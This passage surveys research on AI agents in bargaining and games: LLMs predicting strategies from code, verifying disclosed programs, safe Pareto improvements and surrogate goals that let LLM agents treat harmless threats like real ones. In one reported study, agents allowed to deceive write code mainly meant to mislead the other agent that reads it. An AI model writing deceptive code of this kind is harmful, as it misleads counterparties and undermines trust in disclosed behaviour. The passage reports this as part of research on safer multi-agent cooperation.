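Language models are a poor fit for such proofs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read another agent's policy and predict what it will do. An agent could also write a short program to make its decisions for it.

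In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

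They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, both agents saw the other's code and could rewrite their own. Some agents simply had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deception, and some had permission to deceive. Only the last group regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead its reader. These agents took some advantage of the honest ones but did not earn much more than their opponents.

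Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to simulate which type of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always won.

### When disclosure is false or gives too much away

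Every agent in those experiments saw its opponent's real code. In a market, a deployer could show one program and run another, or replace the program after inspection. Someone would have to verify that the disclosed program is the one that runs, so this remedy may need a trusted platform after all.

Systems need to check whether a disclosure is true as well as whether it looks right. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), a language model solved problems using other agents' reports, one of which was false but correctly formatted. The model's accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when the system checked the reports against the original evidence than when it checked only their format.

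An honest disclosure can also be exploited. If a seller's agent can read that the buyer will pay up to €200 for the bicycle, it has no reason to accept €150. Deployers would therefore want to disclose how their agents respond to fair or tough opponents while keeping their price limits secret. A platform could allow this by inspecting the full program and telling the other side only whether it meets a certain standard.

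### Safe Pareto improvements

Most of these remedies require the parties to agree on a better outcome, which is difficult if they disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two players in Chicken who each expect to dare while the other swerves. Both would see a coin toss to decide who dares as a loss. Similarly, a firm confident of getting its preferred message format, and a payoff of 5, would refuse a coin toss with an average payoff of 4.

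A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement by changing the game so that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original, however the original would have turned out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two hypothetical countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. Normally both countries would raise an army, because an unarmed country risks invasion. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

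The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

| | With armies | What the representatives act on | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
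| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash no longer leads to war. Neither country can lose from the change, and both can see this without knowing how likely a clash is. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

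Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. The argument also assumes that representatives who face the same numbers under different labels will behave the same way. That is plausible for ideal players but less certain for language models, which can respond to the labels.

Many games have no harmless substitute for conflict among their existing options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can create one in more games if they can also commit to pay each other, destroy some of their own payoff, or make deals with outsiders that depend on the game's result. In randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments between the players, made safe Pareto improvements much more common.

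### Harmless threats for language models

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for dealing with threats. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

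*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can treat an ordinary threat and a harmless version of it alike. It uses 101 scenarios, each with both versions. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

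Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model further on examples brought its responses to harmless and ordinary threats much closer together, and so did splitting the task into three separate requests. With separate requests, the model first checked whether a message contained a harmless threat, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten message without seeing the original. Side effects, such as an agent trying to stop people burning money when nobody had threatened it, were fewest with this method.

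The study used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and tested only the agents that received threats. A competitor has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, or it will stick to the ordinary threat. Even if the competitor believes this, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making Bob's agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if the competitor doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

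### When safer conflict encourages higher demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, warns that people may demand more once they know a clash will harm them less.

The example of the bicycle owners with flexible and stubborn agents shows how much harm this could do. Suppose an arbitrator completes the sales that would otherwise fail when two stubborn agents meet, and charges a €40 fee that leaves each owner €30. If the owners chose their agents as before, each would average €45 instead of €37.50. But a stubborn agent now earns €30 against another stubborn one, while a flexible agent would earn only €25. A stubborn agent therefore becomes the dominant choice, every sale goes to arbitration, and each owner gets €30, which is less than the €37.50 they averaged without the arbitrator.

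In the desert example, the countries avoid this problem because their representatives decide what to demand while still treating a clash as war. The bicycle owners could likewise let their agents choose how stubborn to be, but instruct them to treat arbitration as a failed sale. Alternatively, each owner could accept arbitration only if the other's demands were no higher than they would have been without it. That is hard to verify because it depends on what the other agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

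Timing can also cause problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see the other's commitment. By the time they discover that their demands total 120%, it may be too late to agree on a safer way to settle the dispute.
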